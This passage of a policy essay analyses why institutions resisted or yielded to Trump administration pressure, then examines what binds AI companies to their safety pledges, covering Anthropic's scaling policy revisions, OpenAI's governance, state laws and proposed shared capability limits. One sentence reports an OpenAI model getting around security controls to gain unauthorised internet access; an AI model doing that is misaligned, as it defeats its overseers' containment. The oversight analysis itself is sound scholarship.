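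The claim about shareholders also looks doubtful. Jacob Grumbach of the University of California, Berkeley, and Hanna Folsz of Stanford studied the large American companies in the S&P 500 after Trump's January 2025 order against diversity programmes. According to HR Dive, they used executives' statements, securities filings, shareholder votes and an outside database to sort companies into those that kept their programmes and those that dropped them. They compared each company's share price with what they would have expected from similar companies in its industry. HRD's *Turns out, keeping DEI didn't cost companies a thing* reports that they found no meaningful difference in share returns and an average effect on revenue of 0.00. Apple's shareholders voted down a proposal against its diversity programmes, and when Trump criticised the company for it, the share price dipped only briefly.

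Investors evidently didn't punish the companies that held out. But the companies with the most to fear may have given way first, so the study doesn't show what would have happened to them if they had refused. Bloomberg Government's *Corporate Diversity Goals Vanish in Wake of Trump EO* (2025) found that companies, especially federal contractors such as Booz Allen Hamilton, had complied with the order immediately.

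### Clear claims and quick relief

Institutions that settled often had legal claims as good as those of institutions that fought. Paul Weiss was under almost the same order as Perkins Coie, which had won its first emergency court block eight days before Paul Weiss settled. Seven more firms settled after three firms had won such blocks, when it was fairly easy to see that the claims were strong and that courts were granting relief quickly.

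These firms could have expected to win and still doubted that winning would help. A judge can stop an agency from enforcing an order but cannot keep nervous clients from leaving or make a hostile regulator move quickly, and Perkins Coie shrank even after it won.

Resistance seems to have depended more on whether a court could repair the harm an institution feared. A judge can order the Pentagon to return a reporter's pass or an agency to restore a grant, and the Times and Harvard both sued for such orders. CBS had a strong defence against Trump's lawsuit, but winning would not have got Paramount's merger approved. A court could hardly have protected Apple's tariff exemption either. Northwestern is the hardest case to explain this way, because it settled after Harvard and the University of California's employees had shown that judges would protect research money. It did, however, have reason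 to doubt that a ruling would end the pressure.

How quickly an institution needs relief from a court depends on its exposure, and Harvard could withstand a longer wait than a law firm could. When institutions chose to sue, they didn't know how long they would wait, so their lawyers' guesses must have affected the decision more than the actual delay did.

### Employees who could leave, sue or embarrass

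Employees' power to leave worked both for and against resistance. Law firms risked losing deal partners if they fought and associates, whose departure would have hurt them less, if they settled. Law students tried to discourage settling by filing their own court brief. *Student Amicus Brief Signals Recruitment Troubles for Firms Making Deals With Trump* (2025) reports that roughly 30% of the students who signed attended the fourteen top-ranked law schools, where large firms do much of their hiring. But when a student declines a job, someone else will probably take it. Google's employees found in 2026 that their threat to leave had weakened in the same way.

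Lawsuits let employees resist without their employer's agreement. The government froze grants to both the University of California and Northwestern, and leaders at both were willing to negotiate, but only California's employees won a court order. Lawsuits could also fail, as when a judge dismissed the professors' case at Columbia.

Public embarrassment seems to have been most effective when customers added to it. Paramount settled even after the executive producer of *60 Minutes* resigned, while Disney put Kimmel back on the air within a week as viewers urged each other to cancel their subscriptions.

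Protest might also have changed university leaders' minds. Washington Monthly reports that in early 2025 Harvard's administrators were cooperating with the government's antisemitism investigation and privately telling donors that they would choose their battles carefully. Hundreds of students and professors then rallied against a deal, and Cambridge's city council voted unanimously for Harvard to resist. At MIT, 29 campus organisations asked the president to reject the compact a week before she did so. The order of events is consistent with protest having had an effect, but Harvard also received much more intrusive demands just before it refused, and MIT's president had her own objections to the compact.

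Yale is a cleaner test because its leaders' intentions were known before the protests. In July 2026 it emerged that its president, Maurie McInnis, was negotiating to settle a Justice Department investigation into admissions. Students, professors and a new alumni group protested, and state lawmakers threatened the university's tax exemption. The dispute was still going on in early August.

### Refusing together and sharing the loss

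The press cases show most clearly how joint action depends on what each participant must do or give up to join, because many of the same newsrooms decided in 2025 both how to support the Associated Press against the White House and whether to sign the Pentagon's form. The other members of the White House press pool would have had to give up their own places to support the Associated Press in a way that hurt the White House, and they wrote letters instead. They could resist the Pentagon just by leaving its form unsigned, as nearly all their rivals did.

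Universities behaved similarly. Turning down the compact required only a letter, and seven universities did so, but none is known to have paid into the mutual defence fund that Big Ten professors proposed. Only 16 of the 200 largest law firms signed briefs for Perkins Coie, Jenner & Block and WilmerHale, according to *Student Amicus Brief*. Signing cost a firm nothing directly, but it might have attracted the president's attention.

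Even a general statement of principle carried some risk. Arnold (2025), in *Who's Signing On For "Constructive Engagement" in Higher Ed?*, examined the colleges that had signed the April 2025 statement against government intrusion. By 3 May, 514 had signed, about 9% of the country's colleges, and 60% of the signatories were private. A smaller share of colleges signed in states where Trump won a larger share of the 2024 vote. The correlation was −0.70, so the vote statistically accounts for about half the variation between states. Arnold suggests that colleges in Republican states had more to fear from state officials and their own boards. A pattern across states cannot prove why any one president declined to sign, but it suggests that an institution may face pressure from the federal and state governments at once.

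The Education Department had publicly named some colleges as under investigation for antisemitism or racial discrimination, and most of them signed. They may have thought they had little left to lose, or that they needed allies more than other colleges did.

Peers could also make resistance harder by settling. Axios' *As Big Law folds to Trump, some D.C. firms are fighting* (2025) observed that as more law firms gave way, Trump obtained larger concessions with weaker threats, even from firms he seemed to have no grudge against. Later, as the danger fell, even institutions that had settled helped others resist. Washington Monthly notes that Penn, Columbia and Brown were among the three dozen universities that backed Harvard in court in July 2026.

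Perkins Coie and Harvard each went to court before any comparable institution had, which makes them the clearest exceptions to the idea that institutions resist only when others like them do. Anthropic also refused alone and kept refusing after its rivals had signed.

### Exposure, politics, character and agreement

Exposure is the most useful rival explanation and has some statistical support. In early 2025, journalists reported that federal agencies were screening research for words such as "diversity", "women" and "climate crisis". Researchers who used a listed word did not automatically lose a grant. In *Science under Threat?*, Rohner, Vanden Eynde and Widmer (2026) used 28,081 working papers released between January 2020 and June 2026 to study how economists responded. Economists usually circulate working papers before journals review them, so the release dates are close to when the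 papers were written.

Rohner and colleagues called a university exposed if federal money paid for a larger share of its research than at the median American university. After the lists appeared, papers from exposed universities became about 2.5 percentage points less likely to use a listed word when discussing gender, race or the environment, compared with papers from other American universities. The decline also appeared in papers that acknowledged no federal funding, so Rohner and colleagues think self-censorship explains it better than cancelled grants. About half of the decline came from papers whose main question concerned one of these subjects, which suggests that some economists avoided the subject and not just the word. The evidence is weaker for individuals, because when Rohner and colleagues classified authors by their own university and ignored their co-authors', the decline was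 1.2 points and not statistically significant.

In the table, low exposure is associated with refusing the compact, the Pentagon's form and the 2016 iPhone order. The four law firms that sued fit this pattern worst, because they resisted even though the orders threatened their survival. Google and Anthropic are also hard to explain by a simple measure of exposure, because Google signed to keep a contract it could easily have done without, while Anthropic risked billions by refusing.

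Political sympathy explains less. Bloomberg Government's *Big Law Leans Left* (2025) reports that donations by lawyers and staff at large firms moved further left between 2020 and 2024, based on data from Derek Muller, a law professor at Notre Dame. The Washington Free Beacon's *Big Law Shifts Further Left as the American Electorate Does the Opposite* reports that at least three-quarters of employees' donations went to Democrats at 94 of the 100 largest firms, and that most went to Republicans at none. The few partners who run a firm may not share its employees' politics, so a settlement might still have reflected the partners' views. Fox News and Newsmax are clearer evidence against this explanation, because both refused the Pentagon's form.

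*Under Pressure*, a conference paper on the removal of diversity policies, found that state politics were the strongest predictor of whether institutions dropped them, and that public institutions were significantly more likely to do so than private ones. State politics probably matter most because states have their own ways to put pressure on institutions. A public university may have little choice when its legislature and the president want the same thing.

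It is hard to test whether leaders' character explains resistance without judging their character by the decision it is supposed to explain. Tim Cook refused the FBI in 2016, but under him Apple removed ICEBlock on the day it was asked to. Brad Karp rallied law firms against the first Trump administration but settled with the second. Anthropic offers the best evidence for character, since its leaders had set both limits long before the dispute.

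Some institutions that gave way may have partly agreed with the demand. Several of Columbia's trustees already wanted to weaken the university senate. Grumbach told HRD that companies had dropped their diversity programmes because of economic forecasts that proved wrong, "or really their own preferences". An institution that agrees with a demand has little reason to spend money resisting it, and it can blame the government when its staff complain. Paul Weiss fits this explanation worst because it gave up policies it had promoted for years, although the head of its corporate department thought its activism was bad for business.

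### Silent compliance and other gaps

The government chose most of the targets, and it may have picked institutions it expected to give way or particularly disliked. Trump's orders named firms with ties to his opponents, and such firms may have been readier than most to fight him. Eighteen rows, several about the same companies, are too few to separate these explanations statistically. The cases also influenced each other. For example, Harvard saw Columbia concede and get no money back.

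Leaving out institutions that comply before anyone threatens them causes a larger error. Suppose, with invented numbers, that officials want 100 institutions to change and 60 do so without being asked. Officials then threaten 20 of the other 40, and 12 refuse. A researcher who looks only at the public disputes will find that 12 of 20 institutions, or 60%, resisted. But only 32 of the 100 kept their commitments, and officials never threatened 20 of those.

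There are signs that silent compliance has been common:

- Only 8% of S&P 500 companies still used "DEI" or similar language in their annual reports, down from 90% two years earlier, according to Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Evolving Legal and Regulatory Dynamics for DEI Challenges* (2026).
- Of the 50 law firms with the highest revenue, 46 removed or altered references to diversity on their websites, according to a Reuters investigation cited in Best Law Firms' *DEI and Pro Bono Crumble as Trump Bulldozes Big Law*. At most nine of them had made deals with Trump, so at least 37 changed their websites without one.
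- The University of Arizona made an inventory of its diversity activities but refused to release it, citing legal privilege, as AZCIR's *AZ universities quietly dismantled DEI offerings after Trump threatened cuts* (2026) reported.

Changes of wording are an imperfect measure because a company can rename a programme and carry on as before, a possibility Grumbach mentioned to HR Dive. Some institutions also changed little. Minding the Campus' *Trump Is Losing the Campus DEI Battle* (2026), by a critic of diversity programmes, followed 157 university libraries that had endorsed diversity policies in April 2025. By October, fewer than 20% had significantly cut or ended them, and most of those seemed to be responding to state governments.

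If the D.C. Circuit rules against the law firms on appeal, or the First Circuit rules against Harvard, that would not change the fact that they refused, but their legal claims would look weaker and refusing would look more damaging to them.

### Hungary under Viktor Orbán

Fourteen scholars told the First Circuit in July 2026 that the government's treatment of Harvard resembled tactics used in autocracies and weakening democracies, according to States United's *President and Fellows of Harvard College v. U.S. Department of Health*. Hungary is a useful comparison because Viktor Orbán, whose Fidesz party took power in 2010, relied on economic pressure far more than on violence or arrests. But he had a parliamentary supermajority and much more control over the courts than any American president has had.

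Folsz, who worked with Grumbach on the American companies, has also studied people who considered running against Fidesz. Stanford CDDRL's *Economic Retaliation and the Decline of Opposition Quality in Hungary* summarises her results. Tax enforcement rose significantly at companies linked to opposition candidates, and most at those the candidates owned. These companies also lost staff and profits compared with those linked to Fidesz candidates. In a survey experiment, people who depended on the state were about 13% less likely to become opposition candidates.

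One of Folsz's interviews shows how such pressure can work without a threat. In 2019 a respected businessman in the city of Miskolc agreed to stand for the opposition. He withdrew after his wife warned him that their daughter would lose her job at the passport office. Folsz studied candidates, not institutions, but a board considering its exposure may reason the same way.

Foreign companies in Hungary had trouble acting together. *German Companies in Hungary* (2024), from the Berlin research institute IEP, draws on procurement data and six anonymous interviews with companies and business associations. The government imposed special taxes and rules on sectors such as banking and retail, and these fell mainly on foreign owners. German carmakers received subsidies and had good access to ministers, so they had little reason to help a supermarket chain. One interviewee described the attitude as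 "every man for himself". Companies also avoided the courts because they expected long cases, considered the higher courts politicised, and knew that the government could quickly rewrite any rule it lost a case over. Some feared that public criticism would bring more restrictions.

The Hungarian government disputed that investors were unhappy. According to Insurance Journal's *Hungary’s Orban Comes Under Fire From German Investors Decrying Cronyism* (2024), its economy ministry cited a survey in which four out of five German businesses said they would choose Hungary again. That figure may well be accurate, and it would also explain why the other fifth found so few allies.

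Companies did better against a threat they shared. In spring 2024, a draft law would have let the competition authority break up companies because of their economic performance, even if they had broken no rule. It threatened foreign companies in several sectors. Companies, business associations and politicians discussed it intensively with the authorities, who then dropped it. As with the university compact, a broad demand gave many institutions a reason to object at the same time.

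Orbán's allies controlled much of the press by owning it. In 2018 media companies close to Fidesz gave 476 businesses to a new foundation, and the government exempted the merger from competition review. IEP reports that the foundation, together with other friendly outlets and the public broadcasters, had a market share of around 78%. The government also advertised heavily, which made other private media reluctant to lose its business. In July 2020 the editor of Index, a large independent news site, was dismissed, and more than 70 of its journalists resigned. Their resignations did not save Index, but many of them started a new independent news site, Telex, with money from readers.

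Central European University in Budapest had a good legal claim but no quick way to enforce it. In 2017 Hungary passed a law requiring foreign universities to teach in their home country as well. The university was accredited in the United States but did not yet teach there. It started courses in New York, but the Hungarian government would not sign the agreement the university needed to stay. In October 2020 the European Union's highest court ruled that the law was illegal, but by then the university had moved most of its teaching to Vienna.

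## What holds AI companies to their safety pledges

On 24 February 2026, the day Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic his ultimatum about military use, the company published a new safety policy that dropped its best-known promise. Since 2023, it had promised to pause training more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind. Anthropic kept its two limits on military use that week at the risk of losing billions of dollars, but it dropped the promise to pause because it did not expect its competitors to pause too.

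There is no sign that the Pentagon asked for the change. Anthropic had set at least one of the goals that accompanied the new policy by 19 February, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, so the timing was probably a coincidence.

### Who can rewrite the pledges

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a framework that lists dangerous abilities a model might have, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and the safeguards the company intends to use for each. Each company wrote its own framework and can change it.

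| Framework | Who can change it | Notice promised | Who outside could enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | The board, after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust | Publication by the day a change takes effect | Nobody directly; California can enforce a separate framework that state law requires |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Company leaders, with a safety committee overseeing them | None in advance | California, under state law; two attorneys general can enforce related promises about governance |
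| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework | Google's management | None in advance | California, under state law |

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has the most detailed procedure of the three. The chief executive and a "responsible scaling officer" propose changes, and the board decides. The company can publish a new version on the day it takes effect, so outsiders may get no warning. About once a year, a third party checks whether Anthropic followed its own procedures, but not whether its decisions were safe.

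OpenAI and Google both have safety frameworks that allow their safeguards to depend on what competitors do. Under the version OpenAI published in April 2025, it may relax its safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable ones, provided that OpenAI announces the change and concludes that the overall risk will not rise meaningfully. Google DeepMind has said that its adoption of some safeguards may depend on whether other developers adopt them. It published that version of its framework on 4 February 2025, the same day Google deleted its weapons pledge.

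At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, the three companies also jointly promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below limits they had set. No government or court can enforce this promise. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking another part of it, on openness, by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before publishing a full safety report. Google denied breaking the promise, and nothing further happened.

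A company can also fail to keep a pledge without rewriting it. In 2023 OpenAI promised a team working on the control of superhuman AI a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. Fortune reported in May 2024 that the team never received that share, and OpenAI dissolved the team the same month.

### Anthropic's undertaking to pause

Anthropic's original policy defined AI Safety Levels, each with its own list of safeguards. The company said this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety work could not keep up, as quoted in PC Gamer. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the Oxford-based research organisation GovAI, confirms that this commitment covered both development and deployment and stayed in the policy through version 2.2.

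| Date | Version | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | 1.0 | First policy, with the undertaking to pause |
| October 2024 | 2.0 | Full testing every six months instead of every three; more flexible tests |
| March 2025 | 2.1 | New thresholds for weapons and AI research |
| May 2025 | 2.2 | Third-level security no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders |
| February 2026 | 3.0 | Complete rewrite; a conditional promise replaces the undertaking to pause |
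| April 2026 | 3.1 | States that Anthropic may still choose to pause |
| April 2026 | 3.2 | More powers for the Long-Term Benefit Trust |
| May 2026 | 3.3 | New definition of the threshold for novel biological weapons |
| July 2026 | 3.4 | New definition of the threshold for automated AI research |

Some of these revisions came soon after a rule became inconvenient. In 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished one round of tests three days late, and it then doubled the permitted interval between rounds. Its explanation, that the shorter interval had led to rushed testing, is plausible. In May 2025 it narrowed the security requirement in the same month that the requirement first applied to it. But not all the changes weakened the policy, since the April 2026 revision gave the trustees more power.

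Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the February rewrite. First, tests could no longer show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold. For example, its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could not call the risk low, but the results did not prove that the risk was high. Second, the federal government had turned against regulation. Third, a single company might not be able to build some of the safeguards for more capable models. Anthropic cited the research organisation RAND, which had found that security able to stop the most skilled state hackers was "currently not possible".

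The policy itself also argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. This is the same collective-action problem, except that the threat comes from rivals. According to Firstpost, Anthropic also cited "heightened competition" when Business Insider asked about the change.

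Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who follows AI companies closely, reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many informed outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some had concluded that no AI company's safety promises were worth anything. They asked why any other company would make such a promise if the company most associated with safety could not keep one.

Anthropic can fairly answer that it changed the policy openly and before it had reached the highest levels. A footnote had warned since October 2024 that the company might lower its safeguards if a rival crossed a threshold without equivalent ones. But a promise to pause is useful mainly when pausing would hurt the company, and Anthropic withdrew its promise as that situation approached. It had also known in 2023 that it would have competitors.

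### The conditional promise that replaced it

Under the current policy, Anthropic promises to delay development in only two situations. Both involve "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace all of its researchers or that have dramatically accelerated AI progress.

| Situation | What Anthropic must do |
|---|---|
| It has such a model, or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor soon will | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it loses its lead |
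| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk | Delay as needed until its own safeguards are at least as good |

Neither condition is likely to be met soon. Dario Amodei says American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so Anthropic will seldom have clear evidence of a long lead. The second condition fails if even one competitor is careless or secretive. The policy therefore doesn't oblige Anthropic to delay anything in a close race with one reckless competitor. Anthropic also judges for itself whether either condition holds.

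The July revision made the definition of dramatic acceleration harder to meet. Suppose AI progress would have slowed to half its former rate without help from AI systems, but their help restores it. The systems have doubled the pace of research, but the threshold is not met because overall progress has not accelerated. Anthropic wants the threshold to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, and it sees less reason to expect that when progress is steady. That aim is reasonable, but it means a company could rely heavily on AI systems to do its research for a long time before the strictest rules applied.

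Anthropic did delay a model later that year, although its policy did not require it to. On 30 November, Ortutay (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that the company had moved the start of training for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that he would extend it if safety work was not far enough along by January. If Anthropic's lead was about three months, a six-week delay would use up nearly half of it. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company was also moving more than 100 employees from building models to safety and security.

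Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that OpenAI had also delayed training its most powerful models in September, after one of them got around security controls and gained unauthorised internet access. Companies will evidently pause for weeks without a binding promise, but none has yet been seen to accept a delay long enough to lose its position.

Public goals can influence a company without binding it. Anthropic now publishes a roadmap of safety goals that it says are not "hard commitments". One goal was to build an internal system that could find ways around its biological weapons safeguards at least as well as all the outside hackers it pays to look for them. Anthropic set a deadline of 1 January 2027 and reported meeting the goal on 6 October 2026. The company itself judged whether it had met the goal, and it had chosen one it thought it could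 reach.

### The Long-Term Benefit Trust and the share listing

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a group of trustees who select members of Anthropic's board and advise the company's leaders. Anthropic set it up in 2023 so that people with no financial interest in the company would eventually choose most of its directors. John Morley, the Yale professor who explained why law firms collapse, advised on the design.

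Anthropic's trustees have limited control over its safety policy. The board must consult them about changes to the Responsible Scaling Policy but does not need their consent, so they had no veto over the February rewrite. Since April they have been able to demand an outside review of Anthropic's risk reports, which it publishes every three to six months, and they must approve the reviewers. The company also needs their consent if its case for going ahead rests largely on the argument that its competitors are creating the same risks anyway. This power may matter most, because Anthropic used that argument to justify dropping the pause.

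Shareholders can limit the trustees' power too. When Anthropic described the Trust in 2023, it said that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the arrangement without the trustees' agreement. The company wanted to be able to fix the Trust if the experiment failed, but investors could use the same provision to remove it if it cost them too much money.

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, after an offering that raised $81 billion. The listing did not change the trustees' role in safety policy, since Anthropic still listed the July version of the policy as current on 2 December. But it made it easier for shareholders to sue the directors for failing to weigh the company's public purpose against profit, which Delaware law allows because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation. Shareholders need 2% of a private company's shares to bring such a suit, but once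 the company is listed they need only 2% or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At Anthropic's share price on 30 November, the threshold was about 18,800 shares.

Such a suit would be hard to win. Directors are protected if they made an informed and disinterested decision that a sensible person could approve, and people who own no shares cannot sue. Investors can also bring fraud claims if a listed company misleads them about its safety practices. But courts usually excuse vague aspirations, so a company's lawyers have a reason to prefer vague pledges to precise ones.

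Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day Amodei announced the delay, the first evidence of how investors would treat a safety decision. One day's trading is weak evidence, especially as rumours of a codebreaking breakthrough had circulated over the weekend. Shareholders may also have taken the announcement as a sign that the next model was powerful. They could react very differently to a delay that let a competitor overtake Anthropic.

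### OpenAI's foundation and the attorneys general

OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015 and later added a business under the nonprofit's control. In October 2025 it turned that business into a public benefit corporation. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received a stake of about 26%. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities, agreed not to oppose the change after OpenAI made several undertakings:

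- The foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them.
- On safety and security questions, the directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' returns.
- The foundation's safety committee can order safeguards, and can stop the release of a model.
- OpenAI gives Delaware's attorney general advance notice of significant changes to its governance.

These are probably the most enforceable promises any of the three companies has made, because a public official can go to court over them. They protect how OpenAI makes decisions but do not require any particular safeguard, so if the safety committee approves a risky release in good faith, the attorneys general have little to enforce. At the time of the restructuring, every member of the foundation's board except the safety committee's chairman, Zico Kolter, also sat on the company's board, so the foundation's directors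 were mostly supervising themselves.

Formal control of a company can be worth little when employees oppose it, as happened at OpenAI. In November 2023 the nonprofit's board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor. Many of them expected to sell shares soon at a high price. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left. The board had clear legal authority, but like the head of a law firm, it could not run the organisation if its most valuable people were ready to leave. Anthropic's trustees could face the same problem if they chose directors who wanted a long and costly pause.

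### What state laws make binding

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, was the first American law to make large AI developers keep some of their own promises. A company with more than $500 million in annual revenue that trains very large models must publish a safety framework and follow it. It must also report serious safety incidents, normally within 15 days, and may not make materially false statements about how it manages catastrophic risk. The state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation.

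But the company still decides what the framework contains and can weaken it at any time. It has 30 days after a significant change to publish the new version and its reasons. Anthropic could therefore have made its February rewrite of the Responsible Scaling Policy lawfully under SB 53 even if the law had covered the whole policy. Anthropic keeps a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for legal purposes, which makes it less clear how far the law covers the policy's promises.

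An early dispute showed how much the wording of a safety pledge matters. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model without safeguards that its framework required. OpenAI replied that the safeguards applied only to models that could also act independently for long periods, and that it did not think this model could, but it conceded that the wording was ambiguous. A company that writes its own rules can leave them ambiguous and later use the ambiguity as an excuse, though the unclear drafting in this case may well have been an honest mistake.

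A $1 million fine is small for companies of this size. Anthropic's revenue was running at $14 billion a year in February 2026, so it took in that much in less than 40 minutes. Publicity from a lawsuit would probably hurt more than the fine.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require developers to publish frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). An earlier version of the bill would also have forbidden the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, a limit that companies could not have rewritten. Legislators dropped that ban in negotiations with the governor, Kathy Hochul.

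Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large AI developers, starting in 2028, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explained in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). The audits would make it harder for a company to quietly ignore its safety framework, but a company could still pass by weakening the framework first.

These laws are also under federal pressure. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. A White House proposal summarised in AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* would have Congress override such laws, but Congress has not enacted it. Amodei wants any federal law to set a minimum standard and leave states free to go further in most areas.

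### Employees and the OpenAI dismissals

Employees are often the only people who can tell whether a company is keeping its pledge. Until May 2024, OpenAI made this knowledge hard to share through exit agreements that let it cancel the vested shares of departing staff who refused to promise not to criticise it. OpenAI dropped the practice after the press revealed it. Anthropic now promises in its policy that no such agreement will stop anyone from raising safety concerns publicly. The policy also promises that at least 200 employees will see each risk report without redactions. Until July, Anthropic had promised to share the full reports with all staff with ordinary clearance.

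SB 53 protects employees who work on serious safety risks if they report a substantial danger or a violation to the attorney general, federal authorities or people inside the company with power over the matter. It does not list journalists or outside evaluators, an omission that became relevant in October 2026.

On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke its rules on handling sensitive information, which it called a "breach of trust". It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers disputed this and accused the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he had been told the problem was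 how he communicated with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and he replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement.

Both accounts could be partly true, since a researcher can break a confidentiality rule while doing useful safety work. Outsiders can't judge without knowing what information the three shared and what they were allowed to share. Later that month METR published a critical study of OpenAI's systems for monitoring its AI agents, based on three weeks of close access, which is evidence against the idea that OpenAI wanted to silence METR altogether. Either way, other employees now know that contact with an outside evaluator can end in dismissal, and SB 53 may not protect them.

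Resignations seem to have had only a limited effect at Anthropic. Nolan reports that several prominent safety researchers had broken with the company in the months before the listing. The listing still went ahead, and on the day trading began, Jacob Coxon, who had resigned over safety, spoke to more than 100 protesters outside the company's headquarters. Amodei announced the training delay eleven days later. Criticism from people the company wanted to recruit may have contributed to the delay, although he did not say so.

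Amodei thinks recruitment can also strengthen pledges. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he describes asking new employees to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice made them choose Anthropic. He says the other companies almost always become more interested in that practice. He is reporting on his own strategy, but it is a plausible way for employees to pressure companies they never join. It works only while Anthropic has safety practices that its rivals lack.

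### Proposals for shared limits

A company that fears losing a race has less to fear if its rivals slow down too. On 30 November 2026, the same day as Amodei's essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed this in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Under their proposal, AI companies would agree on a series of limits to how capable their systems may become, and would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

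Shared limits need a shared measure. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If *p* is the probability a model gave to each piece of text that actually came next, then

*loss* = average of −ln(*p*), and *perplexity* = e^*loss*

A model that always gives the correct next piece of text a probability of one in eight has a loss of about 2.08 and a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing at random among eight options. Better models score lower on both measures. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, noted with approval that Pachocki published OpenAI's scores even though this let competitors see where the company stood.

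Anthropic answered on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). The company published its own figures and offered to work on shared measures, but saw three drawbacks in using this one as a limit: it misses much of what makes a model capable, companies could easily game it, and it would push them towards more reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning is the second stage of training, in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. It does not count towards the score, so a company that had reached its limit could use it to keep making its models more capable.

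Both companies had disclosed competitive information before anyone required it, which is more than most of the universities or law firms did for each other. Neither has yet accepted a limit. As a small first step, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the state of the art before using it to help build the next one. Amodei wants a law to require perhaps 60 to 90 days.

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security attracted more signatures by requiring less. Six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed it on 9 November. Google, Meta, the United States and China did not. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* reports that the signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared warnings about serious incidents, with no deadlines or common limits. Like the college presidents'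 joint statement in 2025, the call did not commit its signatories to any sacrifice.

Antitrust law may be an obstacle to AI companies acting together, although it probably wasn't one for the law firms. Competitors can legally lobby or sue the government together, but an agreement to hold back better products resembles an agreement to limit output, which the Sherman Act generally forbids. In 1978 engineers argued before the Supreme Court that their profession's ban on competitive bidding protected public safety. The court rejected the argument and held that it was for Congress to decide whether competition was bad for the public.

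Companies have some ways to reduce this antitrust risk. Courts are more tolerant of reasonable technical standards than of limits on output. Each company could also set its own limit using a published measure, which is how Kaplan describes Pachocki's idea, but prosecutors might still see parallel promises as a tacit agreement. The companies could ask the Justice Department beforehand whether it would object, but they would then depend on the goodwill of an administration that has used such dependence to exert pressure. They would be safer if a law imposed the limits.

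Even a perfect agreement among American companies would leave out Chinese developers. Amodei says American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of them, and that authoritarian states must not build AI first. By his figures, unless China joined, American companies could seldom pause together for longer than that without losing their lead, and they might have to resume work sooner.

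### Where the earlier cases are a poor guide

Quick relief in court seems to have mattered a great deal to the institutions that resisted, such as Harvard and Perkins Coie, which could ask a judge to stop the government. It does not help an AI company keep a safety pledge under commercial pressure, because the company cannot get an injunction against a competitor's new model or an impatient shareholder. The company may also give way gradually, through a series of revisions that each have a reasonable explanation, without ever facing a demand it could refuse.

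The Constitution may not protect a promise to withhold a product, even when the threat comes from the government. Anthropic's victory in San Francisco rested on its public statements. A company that quietly kept a dangerous model off the market might have made no statement for officials to punish. It could argue that the way it trains a model is a form of expression, or that forcing its engineers to change the model would be compelled speech, as Apple argued in 2016. No appeals court has settled either point for AI models, and no court has ruled on Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act, because he never carried it out.

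Governments may also want more safety than companies do. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reported that six AI companies signed a voluntary accord with Trump on 29 September 2026 covering internal controls, audits and board oversight. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized its terms as telling the companies to press ahead and police themselves. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering making the accord binding. The administration had punished Anthropic for keeping two limits and was now asking it and its rivals to accept new ones. Giving way to such a demand might make a company safer, and a company might resist it to protect its sales.

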